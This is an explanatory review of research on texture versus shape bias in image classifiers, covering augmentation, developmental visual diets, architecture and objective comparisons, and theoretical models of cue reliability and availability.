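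Training settings that don't change the images can also affect shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a smaller set of sixteen broad categories with many combinations of learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Higher values of both were associated with a higher shape bias, and scores ranged from very roughly 15% to 30%. The researchers suggest that a high learning rate makes training noisier and so acts somewhat like noise in the images. Experiments on augmentation therefore need to hold these settings constant as well as the architecture.

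In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared families of training methods by adding one method at a time to a common baseline, and their results mostly agree with the earlier findings. Methods that distort texture shifted networks towards shape on both the original cue-conflict test (p = 0.003) and the rebuilt version (p = 0.010). Methods that train on conflicting cues and treat the shape as the correct answer had a clear effect only on the rebuilt test (p = 0.018, against 0.181 on the original). This is a partial failure to replicate, but a p-value of 0.181 does not show that there was no effect, particularly if a family contains few networks.

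### Imitating the development of eyesight

Newborns have blurry vision, see little colour, and miss faint differences between light and dark. Lu and colleagues built these limits into the training images and then gradually removed them. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, fitted a smooth curve to each ability, and used the curves to filter the images. They call the schedule a developmental visual diet.

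Acuity, the ability to make out fine detail, sets the amount of Gaussian blur. At the normal adult acuity of 20/20, the blur is barely visible, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. At 20/600, which is thirty times worse, the standard deviation is about 9 pixels.

The network receives a weighted average of the greyscale and full-colour versions of the photograph, and the weight on the colour version grows from 0 to 1 as the age *t* increases.

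For contrast, the method splits the image into waves of different widths and directions, a Fourier transform, and deletes the weak ones. A wave survives only if its power is at least

*T*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>max</sub> · β · (1 − *C*<sub>t</sub>) / max(*t*/λ, 1),

where *P*<sub>max</sub> is the power of the strongest wave, *C*<sub>t</sub> is contrast sensitivity at age *t* on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. With β = 0.0001 and a sensitivity near zero, the filter removes every wave with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. As sensitivity approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the whole image gets through.

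All networks trained for 300 epochs, but they went through development at different speeds. The slowest schedule advanced one month per epoch and reached age 25 at the end of training. The middle schedule advanced two months per epoch and reached age 25 after 150 epochs, and the fastest advanced four months per epoch and reached it after 75. The three schedules also differed in the contrast constants.

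The main results come from ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. A network trained on sharp images had a shape bias of 0.34. The fast schedule raised this to 0.70, the middle one to 0.83 and the slow one to 0.90. The fast schedule also improved accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the middle one lowered it by 4.3 points. If the gain holds up, a network can shift far towards shape without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

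The ordinary network followed texture more often than shape, even though Ecoset's categories are at the level of "dog" rather than individual breeds. Hermann and colleagues had suggested that ImageNet's many dog breeds might encourage the use of texture, but fine distinctions between similar animals cannot be the whole explanation.

The effect also appeared on two other datasets, ImageNet and a small version of ecoset with 280,000 images. It appeared in eight more architectures, including two vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels. These replications make up for some weaknesses in the individual figures. Most figures come from a single training run, and the researchers chose the three schedules from a search over 48 settings partly because of their shape bias. They ran that search only on the small dataset and kept the settings unchanged elsewhere, so the results on the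 other datasets don't depend on separate tuning. But they used the same cue-conflict images throughout, so the chosen settings may still favor those images.

The scores are also not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues usually report the median of the sixteen category scores, whereas the original test's formula pools all the answers. They also trained their baseline networks with colour and blur augmentation and without very small crops, so the baselines already had part of the treatment that Hermann and colleagues found to raise shape bias.

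### Does the order matter?

Training that imitates gradual visual development shows a network blurred, faded images, but augmentation could mix in the same images at random. To test whether the order matters, Lu and colleagues kept the same filter settings and shuffled them in time. In three training runs, the networks that followed the natural order gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the shuffled ones, mostly in the middle and later parts of training.

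The network trained in chronological order had a high shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months, after only ten epochs. The bias stayed fairly stable from then on, even though the later images were clear and had all their texture. The comparison is a demanding one for the chronological order, because a shuffled network still receives degraded images near the end of training. Early training seems to have a lasting influence on which cue the network uses.

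Cai, Lin and colleagues independently tested a similar idea in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025). They trained networks without labels on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn by an infant. For the first 30% of training, the images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, with no contrast stage. Ordinary augmentation followed. Throughout training, an extra objective made the networks represent neighbouring video frames similarly.

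In each of four combinations of architecture and learning method, training in the natural order gave a higher shape bias than standard training, by 0.1, 4.0, 4.7 and 9.3 points. Shape bias was also 2.3 to 10.9 points higher with the natural order than with the shuffled order. The shuffled order sometimes gave a lower shape bias than standard training.

This supports the claim about order better than the claim about size. The standard networks were trained without the objective for neighbouring frames, so blur and colour alone may not explain the gains over them. Only three of the sixteen object categories were usable, and the score used a slightly different denominator from the usual one. The highest score was 45.1%, although Cai and colleagues describe the resulting shape bias as human-like. On plain silhouettes, the staged networks did better than the standard ones in one combination, worse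 in another, and equally well in two.

### Contrast and blur

The small gains in that study are roughly what Lu and colleagues would predict for a schedule without contrast. They trained separate ResNet-50s with every combination of the three abilities (acuity, colour and contrast). Shape bias was 0.41 with acuity alone and 0.44 with acuity and colour, not far above the baseline of 0.34. It was 0.73 with contrast alone and 0.85 with all three.

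This was unexpected, because earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on blur. Each figure comes from one network, but the difference of 0.32 between contrast and acuity is much larger than the variation visible elsewhere in the study. The effect of blur is less certain. The baseline averaged about 0.43 over training in another experiment in the study, so 0.41 may not be an improvement. But the baseline already included some blurred images, so adding more had less room to help. Hermann and colleagues also found a modest effect when they added blur to a training recipe that had none.

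The "contrast" filter deletes a photograph's weak waves, whereas lowering contrast in the everyday sense makes the photograph look washed out but keeps all of its waves. In most photographs the weak waves are mainly fine detail, so the filter removes much of what blur removes. But it selects waves by strength rather than width, so it can keep a sharp, strong edge while removing a faint, broad pattern. The finding is therefore that discarding weak detail works better than discarding all fine detail. Lu and colleagues describe the filter as an approximation of infant vision, although gentler versions gave similar results.

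### Comparison with children

The scores of real children come from *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023). The researchers tested 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, and three adults, on 240 of the original cue-conflict images mixed with 160 ordinary photographs. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds. The children then pointed to one of sixteen icons on a laminated sheet, with no time limit, and an experimenter recorded the answer. To keep the children interested, the researchers presented the task as training for a character such as a spy or a safari guide, and let them stop after any block of twenty images.

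Children aged four to six had a shape bias of 0.88. All age groups, including adults, scored between about 0.88 and 0.97, and Huber and colleagues found no sign that the strategy changes with age. The network on the slow schedule scored 0.90, which is within this range. The network on the middle schedule scored close to the range, and the one on the fast schedule scored clearly below it.

An equal score does not mean that the network acquired its preference in the way children do. The youngest children in the study were four and already had a strong preference for shape, so the data cannot show whether blurry early vision produced it. Lu and colleagues point to research showing a shape bias in children of around two, close to the simulated 20 months at which it emerged in their networks. But "shape bias" has another meaning in that research. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the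 Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* explains that the usual task tests whether a child who is shown simple made-up objects extends a new name to objects of the same shape. The child has to know that shape matters for names, but does not have to recognise a cat beneath the texture of an elephant.

Children born with cataracts provide more direct evidence about early vision. Even after surgery, some have lasting trouble perceiving how the features of a face are arranged. Lu and colleagues attribute this to missing part of the normal, gradual development of vision, but the cause may instead be that these children had no patterned vision in their first weeks or months.

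### What caused the change

ResNet-50 can learn to rely mostly on texture or mostly on shape, depending on how its training images look, so its architecture does not force it to prefer texture. Because the researchers changed the training images themselves, these experiments support the conclusion that the images cause the difference, which a comparison of already trained networks could not.

Hermann and colleagues tested the same point more directly by training networks on conflict images from the start. They trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the texture, and compared how quickly and how well each learned. Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones, gave the fairest comparison because both tasks use the same 26 letters and perfect accuracy is possible on each. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small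 ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letters. If convolutional networks had a strong built-in preference for texture, the small letters should have been easier.

A network's architecture also limits how well it learns shape. BagNet-17, whose windows are 17 pixels wide, learned texture better than shape on both the Navon figures and the style-transfer images. Among networks that can use the whole image, shape bias under standard random crops ranged from 11.2% for VGG-16 to 28.2% for AlexNet, a wider gap than changing the crop produced in any one network. Those two networks differ in depth and accuracy as well as design, so the gap has no single explanation, but it shows that shape bias depends on more than the training images.

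Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the ImageNet training data induce the texture bias. Later experiments suggest that the bias also depends on how the training recipe alters each photograph before the network processes it. Hermann and colleagues used the same photographs and labels throughout their series, and the majority of matching answers still switched from texture to shape. These experiments do not isolate which property of the altered images matters most. Repainting separates texture from the label, noise hides faint detail, and a larger crop preserves more of the outline, so each could favour shape for a different reason.

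## Why augmentation changes which cue a classifier follows

To make as few errors as possible, a classifier has to rely on the cue that better predicts the label, and augmentation can change which cue that is. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how.

### A calculation with two cues

Suppose there are two equally common classes, cats and elephants. An image's texture points to the right class 90% of the time and its shape 80% of the time, independently given the class. The odds of being right are then 9:1 for texture and 4:1 for shape.

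If an image has a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, the animal is an elephant when texture is right and shape is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It is a cat when texture is wrong and shape is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The best possible classifier therefore predicts "elephant" with a confidence of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 9/13, or about 69%.

This classifier follows texture whenever texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. It still uses shape, because its confidence rises to 36/37 (about 97%) when the two cues agree.

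Now replace the texture in a fraction *q* of the training images with that of a class picked at random. Texture is right in only half of the altered images, so its overall reliability becomes

0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* = 0.9 − 0.4*q*.

When *q* exceeds 0.25, texture is right less than 80% of the time, and the best classifier follows shape. At *q* = 0.5, texture is right 70% of the time, and the classifier's confidence in shape when the cues conflict is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 12/19.

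| Share of images altered (*q*) | Reliability of texture | Cue followed in a conflict | Confidence | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | texture | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 86% | texture | 61% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 80% | either | 50% | 80–90% |
| 0.5 | 70% | shape | 63% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | shape | 80% | 80% |

The last column shows that following shape instead of texture lowers accuracy on clean images, where texture is still a useful cue. Both cues are right on 72% of clean images and both are wrong on 2%. They conflict on the remaining 26%, with texture right on 18% of all images and shape on 8%. A classifier that follows shape is therefore 80% accurate, compared with 90% for one that follows texture. The ResNet-50s of Hermann and colleagues also lost accuracy as their shape bias rose, though less than in this example.

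Stylized-ImageNet corresponds to *q* = 1, since Geirhos and colleagues restyled every image with a randomly chosen painting. Noise and blur are harder to place on this scale because they weaken texture instead of replacing it. In the calculation, the classifier switches suddenly from texture to shape at *q* = 0.25, while measured shape bias rises gradually. A gradual rise would be expected if the clarity of the cues varies between photographs, because the classifier would then switch to shape at a lower *q* for some conflicts than for others.

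With more classes, less augmentation is needed to change which cue the classifier follows, because a random texture is less likely to match the correct class by chance. It matches half the time with two classes but only once in a thousand with 1,000. If each cue's errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the threshold for *q* drops from 0.25 with two classes to about 0.11 with 1,000.

### The same calculation for crops

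Random cropping can make a classifier favor texture over shape. Suppose shape indicates the correct class 95% of the time and texture 90%. If a fraction *r* of the crops show only a flank or a patch of skin, shape is reduced to a 50% guess in those crops, while texture remains as reliable as before. The overall reliability of shape is then 0.95 − 0.45*r*, so texture becomes the more reliable cue once *r* exceeds 1/9.

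Before running their cropping experiments, Hermann and colleagues proposed that crops of a large central object show varying parts of its outline, which makes shape less reliable relative to texture. All four networks had a higher shape bias with centre crops, which agrees with the prediction but does not test the mechanism directly.

### Can the classifier tell which images are altered?

The main assumption is that the classifier can't tell augmented images from clean ones. If it could, it would follow texture in clean images and shape in augmented ones, and would keep its 90% accuracy on clean images. Its answer to a cue-conflict image would then depend on whether that image looked more like the clean training images or the augmented ones.

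This assumption is doubtful for both restyling and cropping. Brushstrokes are easy to recognise, and a crop without an outline looks different from a crop with one. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary images could therefore learn to treat them differently.

The assumption that the cues fail independently matters less. If shape and texture tend to fail on the same images, the confidences change, but the classifier still follows the more reliable cue. Let *b* be the probability that both cues are right. Texture alone is right with probability 0.9 − *b* and shape alone with probability 0.8 − *b*, so texture is more likely to be the correct cue for any value of *b*.

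### Augmentation as averaging

The calculation is a special case of a general result. Let *L*(θ, *x*) be the loss, a measure of the error that a network with weights θ makes on a labelled image *x*. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training images. With augmentation, each training step first applies a random transformation *g* to the image. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that these steps amount to minimising a different loss, averaged over all the transformed copies:

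*L̄*(θ, *x*) = E<sub>g</sub>[*L*(θ, *gx*)].

In the example, *g* leaves the image unchanged with probability 1 − *q* and replaces its texture with probability *q*. The averaged loss is therefore (1 − *q*) times the loss on the clean image plus *q* times the expected loss on the altered one. The network moves towards shape only because texture predicts the label less reliably in the mixture of clean and altered images, since the loss has no term for shape.

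Chen, Dobriban and Lee also work out when averaging helps. If a transformed image is exactly as likely to occur as the original, which is roughly true of a mirror image, averaging reduces the variance of an estimate without changing its expected value. If the two are only approximately as likely, averaging also introduces a bias, which can outweigh the reduction in variance. Restyling is far from meeting the condition, because a cat made of brushstrokes is not a likely photograph. It affects shape bias by changing which classifier is best, not by estimating the same classifier more precisely.

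Their theorems cover transformations that can be undone, such as rotations, but not noise or masking. The averaging formula, however, holds for any random change.

Averaging over transformations can in principle produce exact invariance. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) shows that augmentation has the same optimum as building the invariance into the network, provided the network has no nonlinear units and is trained with squared error on every transformed copy of every example. Image classifiers meet none of these conditions, which may help explain why Bouchacourt and colleagues measured so little added invariance from cropping and flipping.

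### What contrastive training keeps

Contrastive systems such as SimCLR learn without labels by matching two altered views of the same photograph, so how well a cue predicts the class cannot directly affect training. The augmentations therefore matter even more, because they determine what the two views have in common.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a theorem about what such a system learns. They describe an image as *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *f* is a process that turns hidden variables into pixels. The content *c* consists of the variables that augmentation never changes, and the style *s* of those that it may change. An augmented view is *x̃* = *f*(*c*, *s̃*), with the same content and partly new style. The network *g* minimises

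E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*)).

The first term makes the two views' representations agree. The second rewards entropy *H*, a measure of how widely the representations spread out, and so prevents the network from giving every image the same representation. By the theorem, *g*(*x*) at the minimum contains all the information about content and none about style.

The proof starts from a function that depends only on content and spreads its outputs evenly over the available space. This function makes the first term zero and maximizes the entropy, so any other solution must do the same. A solution that depended on style would give different outputs for some pairs of views, making the first term positive. The even spread ensures that no content is lost.

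The result depends on several assumptions:

- *f* is smooth and invertible, so each image corresponds to exactly one setting of the hidden variables.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of them can occur.
- Augmentation never alters content, while every style variable has some chance of changing to a range of nearby values.
- The representation has as many dimensions as the content.
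- Training has unlimited data and finds the global minimum.

Content and style may depend on each other, which matters here because an animal's fur depends on its species.

By this definition, the researcher's choice of augmentation determines what counts as content. If the views differ in texture, texture is style and the network should discard it. If cropping changes which part of an outline is visible, the views no longer share the whole outline, so it cannot be content. If the views differ only by mirroring, both fur and outline are content. Like a natural latent, content can be recovered from either view, but here a researcher decides how the views differ.

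The theorem also requires less augmentation than the two-cue calculation. With labels, texture remains the preferred cue until *q* passes a threshold. In the contrastive setting, any positive chance of a change in texture is enough, because even rare disagreements between views keep the loss above its minimum. This result holds only for a perfectly trained network of the right size. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the representation more dimensions than the content needed, it also encoded some style.

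They then tested the theory on rendered images of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, with known positions, rotations and colours. They trained a ResNet-18 contrastively and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from its representation. With small crops alone, the score was 0.14, the same as guessing among seven classes, while the background's hue could be recovered perfectly. The score for the object was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 1.00 with both augmentations.

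Crops and colour distortion are not supposed to change the object's class, so the theorem predicts that the network should have kept information about the class in all three cases. The researchers suggest that the network used shortcuts instead. They also note that augmented images can differ from anything the rendering process would produce, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what augmentation removes than for guaranteeing what the network keeps.

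Later theory has addressed some of these limits without removing them. *Position* (2025), which calls for a more empirically grounded theory, points out that current models cannot represent common augmentations such as heavy crops. It also warns that changing an augmentation can make some hidden variables impossible to learn. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that strong augmentation makes views of different images from the same class overlap, so matching views of each image also groups the class together. Crops of two cats' flanks overlap more easily than views of two whole cats in different poses. This would favour texture, although the theory is not specifically about texture.

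The 2021 theorem recovers content only as a block, so it can't separate shape from texture if augmentation leaves both unchanged. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows that augmentation can also separate the factors within the block. The method varies each factor by a different, recorded amount and identifies the factor by its pattern of variation. The proof assumes a Gaussian model, and the experiments use simple synthetic images with known factors.

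### Cues that are easy to extract

The two-cue calculation assumes that a network can read both cues equally well. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, provide the closest experimental test of it. They laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the label. The object itself was always right. They trained two convolutional networks on these images and tested them on conflicts:

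| Texture matches label in training | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

As predicted, texture answers increase with the reliability of texture. An ideal classifier would follow the object in every row except the last, where both cues are perfect, but these networks already slightly favoured texture at 25%. This is partly because they recognised objects poorly, naming only 30.5% of them even when texture was useless. Which cue a network follows depends on how reliable each cue is once the network has extracted it, not on how reliable it is in principle.

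Park and colleagues also trained only a final classifier on various fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. Object answers still outnumbered texture answers, 44.9% to 29.3%, when texture was 75% reliable. Whether a classifier follows the same textures can therefore depend on which features are already available.

Making texture less reliable had no lasting effect in these experiments. After one more epoch on images with highly predictive textures, the network from the first row followed texture in 82.7% of conflicts. Lu and colleagues, however, found that a shape bias acquired early survived later training on clear photographs. The natural textures in those photographs are probably less predictive than Park's artificial ones, which may explain the difference.

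Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two cues and made one more available by multiplying its signal. Networks could prefer this cue even when it was less predictive. When the stronger cue was 85% reliable and the other was 90% reliable but 64 times weaker, deeper networks showed a greater preference for the stronger one. Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias.

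They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In it, the network relies more on the cue with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the strength of the cue's signal and μ measures how predictive the cue is. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time, 0.84 for 80% and 0.52 for 70%. Applied roughly to the earlier example at *q* = 0.5, where shape is 80% reliable and texture 70%, the formula implies that the network would still rely more on texture if texture's signal were more than about 1.6 times as strong as shape's. The derivation uses several approximations, so the experiments are better evidence than this exact ratio.

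The effect also appears in photographs. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify birds whose backgrounds varied in how well they predicted the class. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that textures and backgrounds are highly available because they cover so many pixels.

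Augmentation can change which cue a classifier follows without making any cue less predictive. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, give the example of cows that usually stand on grass. Blurring the images makes the fine texture of grass harder to learn, so the network learns more about the cow. In an experiment, they added a misleading feature to small photographs and moved it by up to two pixels at random in each epoch. Moving it left the rest of the image unchanged, yet accuracy on test images improved significantly because the feature had become harder to learn. Noise and blur may hide texture completely in some images and make it harder to learn in others.

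Recent theory supports the idea that a network may ignore a useful cue. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training learns only one of two useful features per class, while training with a suitable augmentation learns both. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) find that a feature shared by most of the training examples still has a large influence after training. They prove this for linear networks, which were nearly unbiased in the 2023 experiments. The proof is compatible with those experiments because it concerns features that are more common, while the experiments concerned features with a stronger signal.

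Coarse patterns can be a more available cue than fine texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which texture, not shape, defines the class. The networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse patterns, even though finer detail predicted the label better.

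## Comparisons of architecture, training objective and scale

The training images alone determine how well a cue predicts the label, but a network's design may also affect how easily it can extract the cue. If small local filters make texture easy to extract and shape hard, the preference for texture comes partly from the convolutional architecture. Researchers have varied the architecture, training objective and network size to find out how much of the preference comes from the network itself.

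### Whether convolutional networks can learn shape

In the test with Navon figures (large letters made of small ones), AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. Hermann and colleagues also trained the two networks to name the shape or the texture of other images with conflicting cues. In all, they used three sets:

- the style-transfer images from the cue-conflict test;
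- photographs spoiled by 19 kinds of disturbance, such as fog or motion blur, where the kind of disturbance counted as the texture;
- 3,250 Navon figures, tilted by up to 45 degrees.

They repeated each task with between 5% and 100% of the training images to see how much data the networks needed to learn each cue. The test images were partly new to the networks. For example, a network trained to name large letters had to recognise them when they were made of small letters it had never seen in training.

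Both networks could learn to name the shape in all three sets. The style-transfer images are harder to interpret than the Navon figures because nobody knows how accurately even an ideal observer could name their textures. The method that produced them also relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so they are not independent of the kind of network under test.

Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning shape. But texture was useless in these tasks, whereas in an ordinary photograph both shape and texture usually indicate the right class. A network that can learn shape may therefore still rely on texture in ordinary photographs.

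### Comparing architectures

If convolution caused the preference for texture, replacing it should weaken the preference. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that used local attention in place of every convolution. Each position drew on a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, with weights that depended on the neighbourhood's content. They also tested the CORnets, three networks modelled on the primate visual system.

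| Network | Shape bias | Shape matches | Texture matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with convolution | 23.2% | 14.4% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 with local attention | 20.2% | 12.8% | 50.7% |
| CORnet-Z | 14.9% | 9.2% | 52.2% |
| CORnet-S | 20.3% | 13.3% | 51.9% |
| CORnet-R | 36.7% | 19.6% | 33.8% |

Replacing convolution with local attention made almost no difference to ResNet-50's texture-versus-shape bias. The two versions used the same training settings and differed by three points, which is about what separate training runs of one network can produce. The fixed filters of convolution are therefore probably not the cause of the bias. Locality could still be the cause, because each attention layer also combined only neighbouring positions.

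CORnet-S scored highest on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with neural and behavioural data, but it followed texture about as often as an ordinary ResNet-50. CORnet-R followed texture less often. Its recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the network, may help it combine distant parts of an object. However, Hermann and colleagues tested the CORnets as released, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

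Hermann and colleagues understate the effects of architecture when they describe them as "small but significant" and the effect of augmentation as much larger. AlexNet and VGG-16 differed by 17 points with the same random crops, while noise, the most effective single augmentation, added only 11 points to ResNet-50's score. Augmentation had the larger effect only when several changes were combined, which added about 36 points in the same number of epochs.

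That comparison also favours augmentation, because the researchers picked the combined changes for their effect on shape bias, while nobody designed AlexNet or VGG-16 with shape bias in mind. The results do show that no architecture in these experiments had a shape bias above 50% with standard training, while a ResNet-50 could exceed that with different augmentation.

Better architectures seem to extract more shape information. Among 16 accurate ImageNet models with the same training settings, Hermann and colleagues found that the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias and more shape matches, while texture matches showed no clear trend. In the augmentation experiments, by contrast, accuracy fell as shape bias rose. Kim and colleagues found the same difference on the original cue-conflict images, where higher accuracy went with more shape preference when only the architecture varied, and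 with more texture preference when only the training varied.

Kim and colleagues also compared three kinds of transformer on their rebuilt test, which measures sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. They tested the plain vision transformer, Swin, which restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and CMT, which combines attention with convolutions. Swin and CMT were both more sensitive to shape than the plain transformer, which fits poorly with the idea that local processing makes networks neglect shape. The ranking was different on the original test, where CMT's shape preference was close to the plain transformer's and Swin's was lower.

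### Changing the training objective

ImageNet's labels, with their many dog breeds, are another possible source of the bias. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested networks that had learned from the photographs without labels, using four objectives:

- Rotation: the network has to tell whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Exemplar: the network has to give similar representations to altered copies of one photograph.
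- BigBiGAN: the network learns alongside an image generator.
- SimCLR: the network matches two altered views of the same photograph.

The researchers froze these networks' convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels so that the networks could classify objects. They did the same with the ordinary supervised networks. The match rates and accuracies in the table are for ResNet-50.

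| Training | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 | Shape matches | Texture matches | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 29.8% | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Exemplar | 29.9% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| BigBiGAN | – | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | – | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentations | – | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

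SimCLR's shape bias is 15 points above that of ordinary supervised training, but this advantage seems to come from its augmentations and not from training without labels. SimCLR uses colour distortion and blur, which raise shape bias by themselves. When Hermann and colleagues trained a supervised network with the same augmentations, its shape bias was 40.4%, slightly higher than SimCLR's (last row). It also classified more shapes correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall.

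The control used the same training setup and augmentations as SimCLR, which was trained for 1,000 epochs, so some of the rise from 21.9% to 40.4% may come from longer training. This doesn't affect the comparison between the control and SimCLR.

Rotation training could plausibly discourage reliance on texture by itself, because a texture such as gravel looks much the same at any angle and so doesn't reveal how far a photograph has been turned. In ResNet-50, rotation training mostly reduced texture matches but hardly changed shape matches.

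AlexNet's shape bias was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's under all three objectives tested on both. Architecture and objective thus seem to act largely independently. No combination of the two reached a shape bias of 50%.

The labels used to train the final layers could have reintroduced the preference for texture, so Hermann and colleagues also classified each conflict image by its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, without training any final layers. In ResNet-50, the neighbours matched the texture more often than the shape under all four objectives they tested this way, which did not include SimCLR. For BigBiGAN, 34.9% matched the texture and 15.9% the shape. The labels therefore can't fully explain the preference for texture.

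### The case that texture bias is architectural

In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from this literature, arguing that texture bias follows from the design of convolutional networks and that neither more data nor augmentation will remove it. Small receptive fields favour local statistics over long-range structure. Pooling then discards the exact positions of features, although a global shape consists of the positions of its parts. On this view, augmentation can teach a network to ignore certain textures, but it doesn't change the receptive fields or pooling, and the preference for texture returns when the images change.

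Several earlier results support this view. When Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of a silhouette, the networks they tested gave the same labels as before. Park and colleagues found that one epoch of training on images with highly predictive textures was enough to make a network follow texture again. Even a network with a high shape bias may not use global shape. Lu and colleagues tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form one of 16 hidden shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images identified only 14.3% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

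*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also supports an architectural explanation. It tests models on pairs of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, that differ only in how the same 16 square pieces are arranged. The models that did well relied on interactions between distant parts of the image.

Kayyam adds in the accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, that apparent shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments of an outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* agrees that convolutional networks rely heavily on local shape, but finds that modern training or newer architectures can reduce this.

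Kayyam's own experiment uses 5,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each contains either a square filled with a grating or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position, so a network can solve the task using shape or texture alone. Kayyam trained a small convolutional network, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolution or pooling) and a convolutional network with sparse activity. Each trained for ten epochs, and the results are averages over ten runs.

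All four networks were almost perfect when shape and texture indicated the same class. When Kayyam swapped the textures, so that squares had dots and circles had gratings, the networks mostly classified by texture, and their accuracy at naming the shape fell sharply. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse network relied on shape more than the others.

Both cues predicted the labels perfectly, so the networks could have used either, but they used texture. This is good evidence of a preference for texture. It doesn't conflict with the learnability tests, in which the networks had to use shape to predict the labels.

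This result is much weaker evidence that convolution causes the preference for texture. The multilayer perceptron also favoured texture, although it has neither of the features that Kayyam blames. Kayyam even states in the slides that any reliance on texture in this network must come from the data alone. The vision transformer, which can compare distant patches directly, favoured texture too. The experiment shows that several kinds of network favour texture, at least on these images.

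The images may explain the preference for texture. A circle that just fits inside a square covers about 79% of it, so the two shapes differ only in the corners, or about 21 pixels in an object ten pixels wide. The two textures, a grating and dots, differ across the whole object, which probably makes texture the more available cue.

The experiment also used no augmentation, so it can't show that augmentation fails. Lu and colleagues provide a more relevant test. Their slowest developmental schedule, which changes only the training images, raised a ResNet-50's score on the hidden shapes to 36.2%, more than four times the ordinary network's score and higher than any other model's in their tests. If augmentation left the mechanism intact, it should not have helped this much on a task that depends on how scattered elements are arranged. But people find these shapes easily, and a network that misses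 nearly two thirds of them may well be limited by its architecture.

The preference can also change without retraining. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) took a trained ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 21.4% and edited only the cue-conflict images. Removing the texture from the background raised the score to 66.3%, and shrinking the object to half its size as well raised it to 87.7%. Based on the published percentages, shape matches rose from about 14% of the images to about 50%, so the increase was not only due to fewer texture answers.

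Kayyam also considers background texture a flaw in the original test and recommends putting texture only on the object. When the test was changed this way, this ResNet-50 classified images by shape more often than by texture. Architecture alone can't determine the preference, since it reversed in the same network when texture covered a smaller area.

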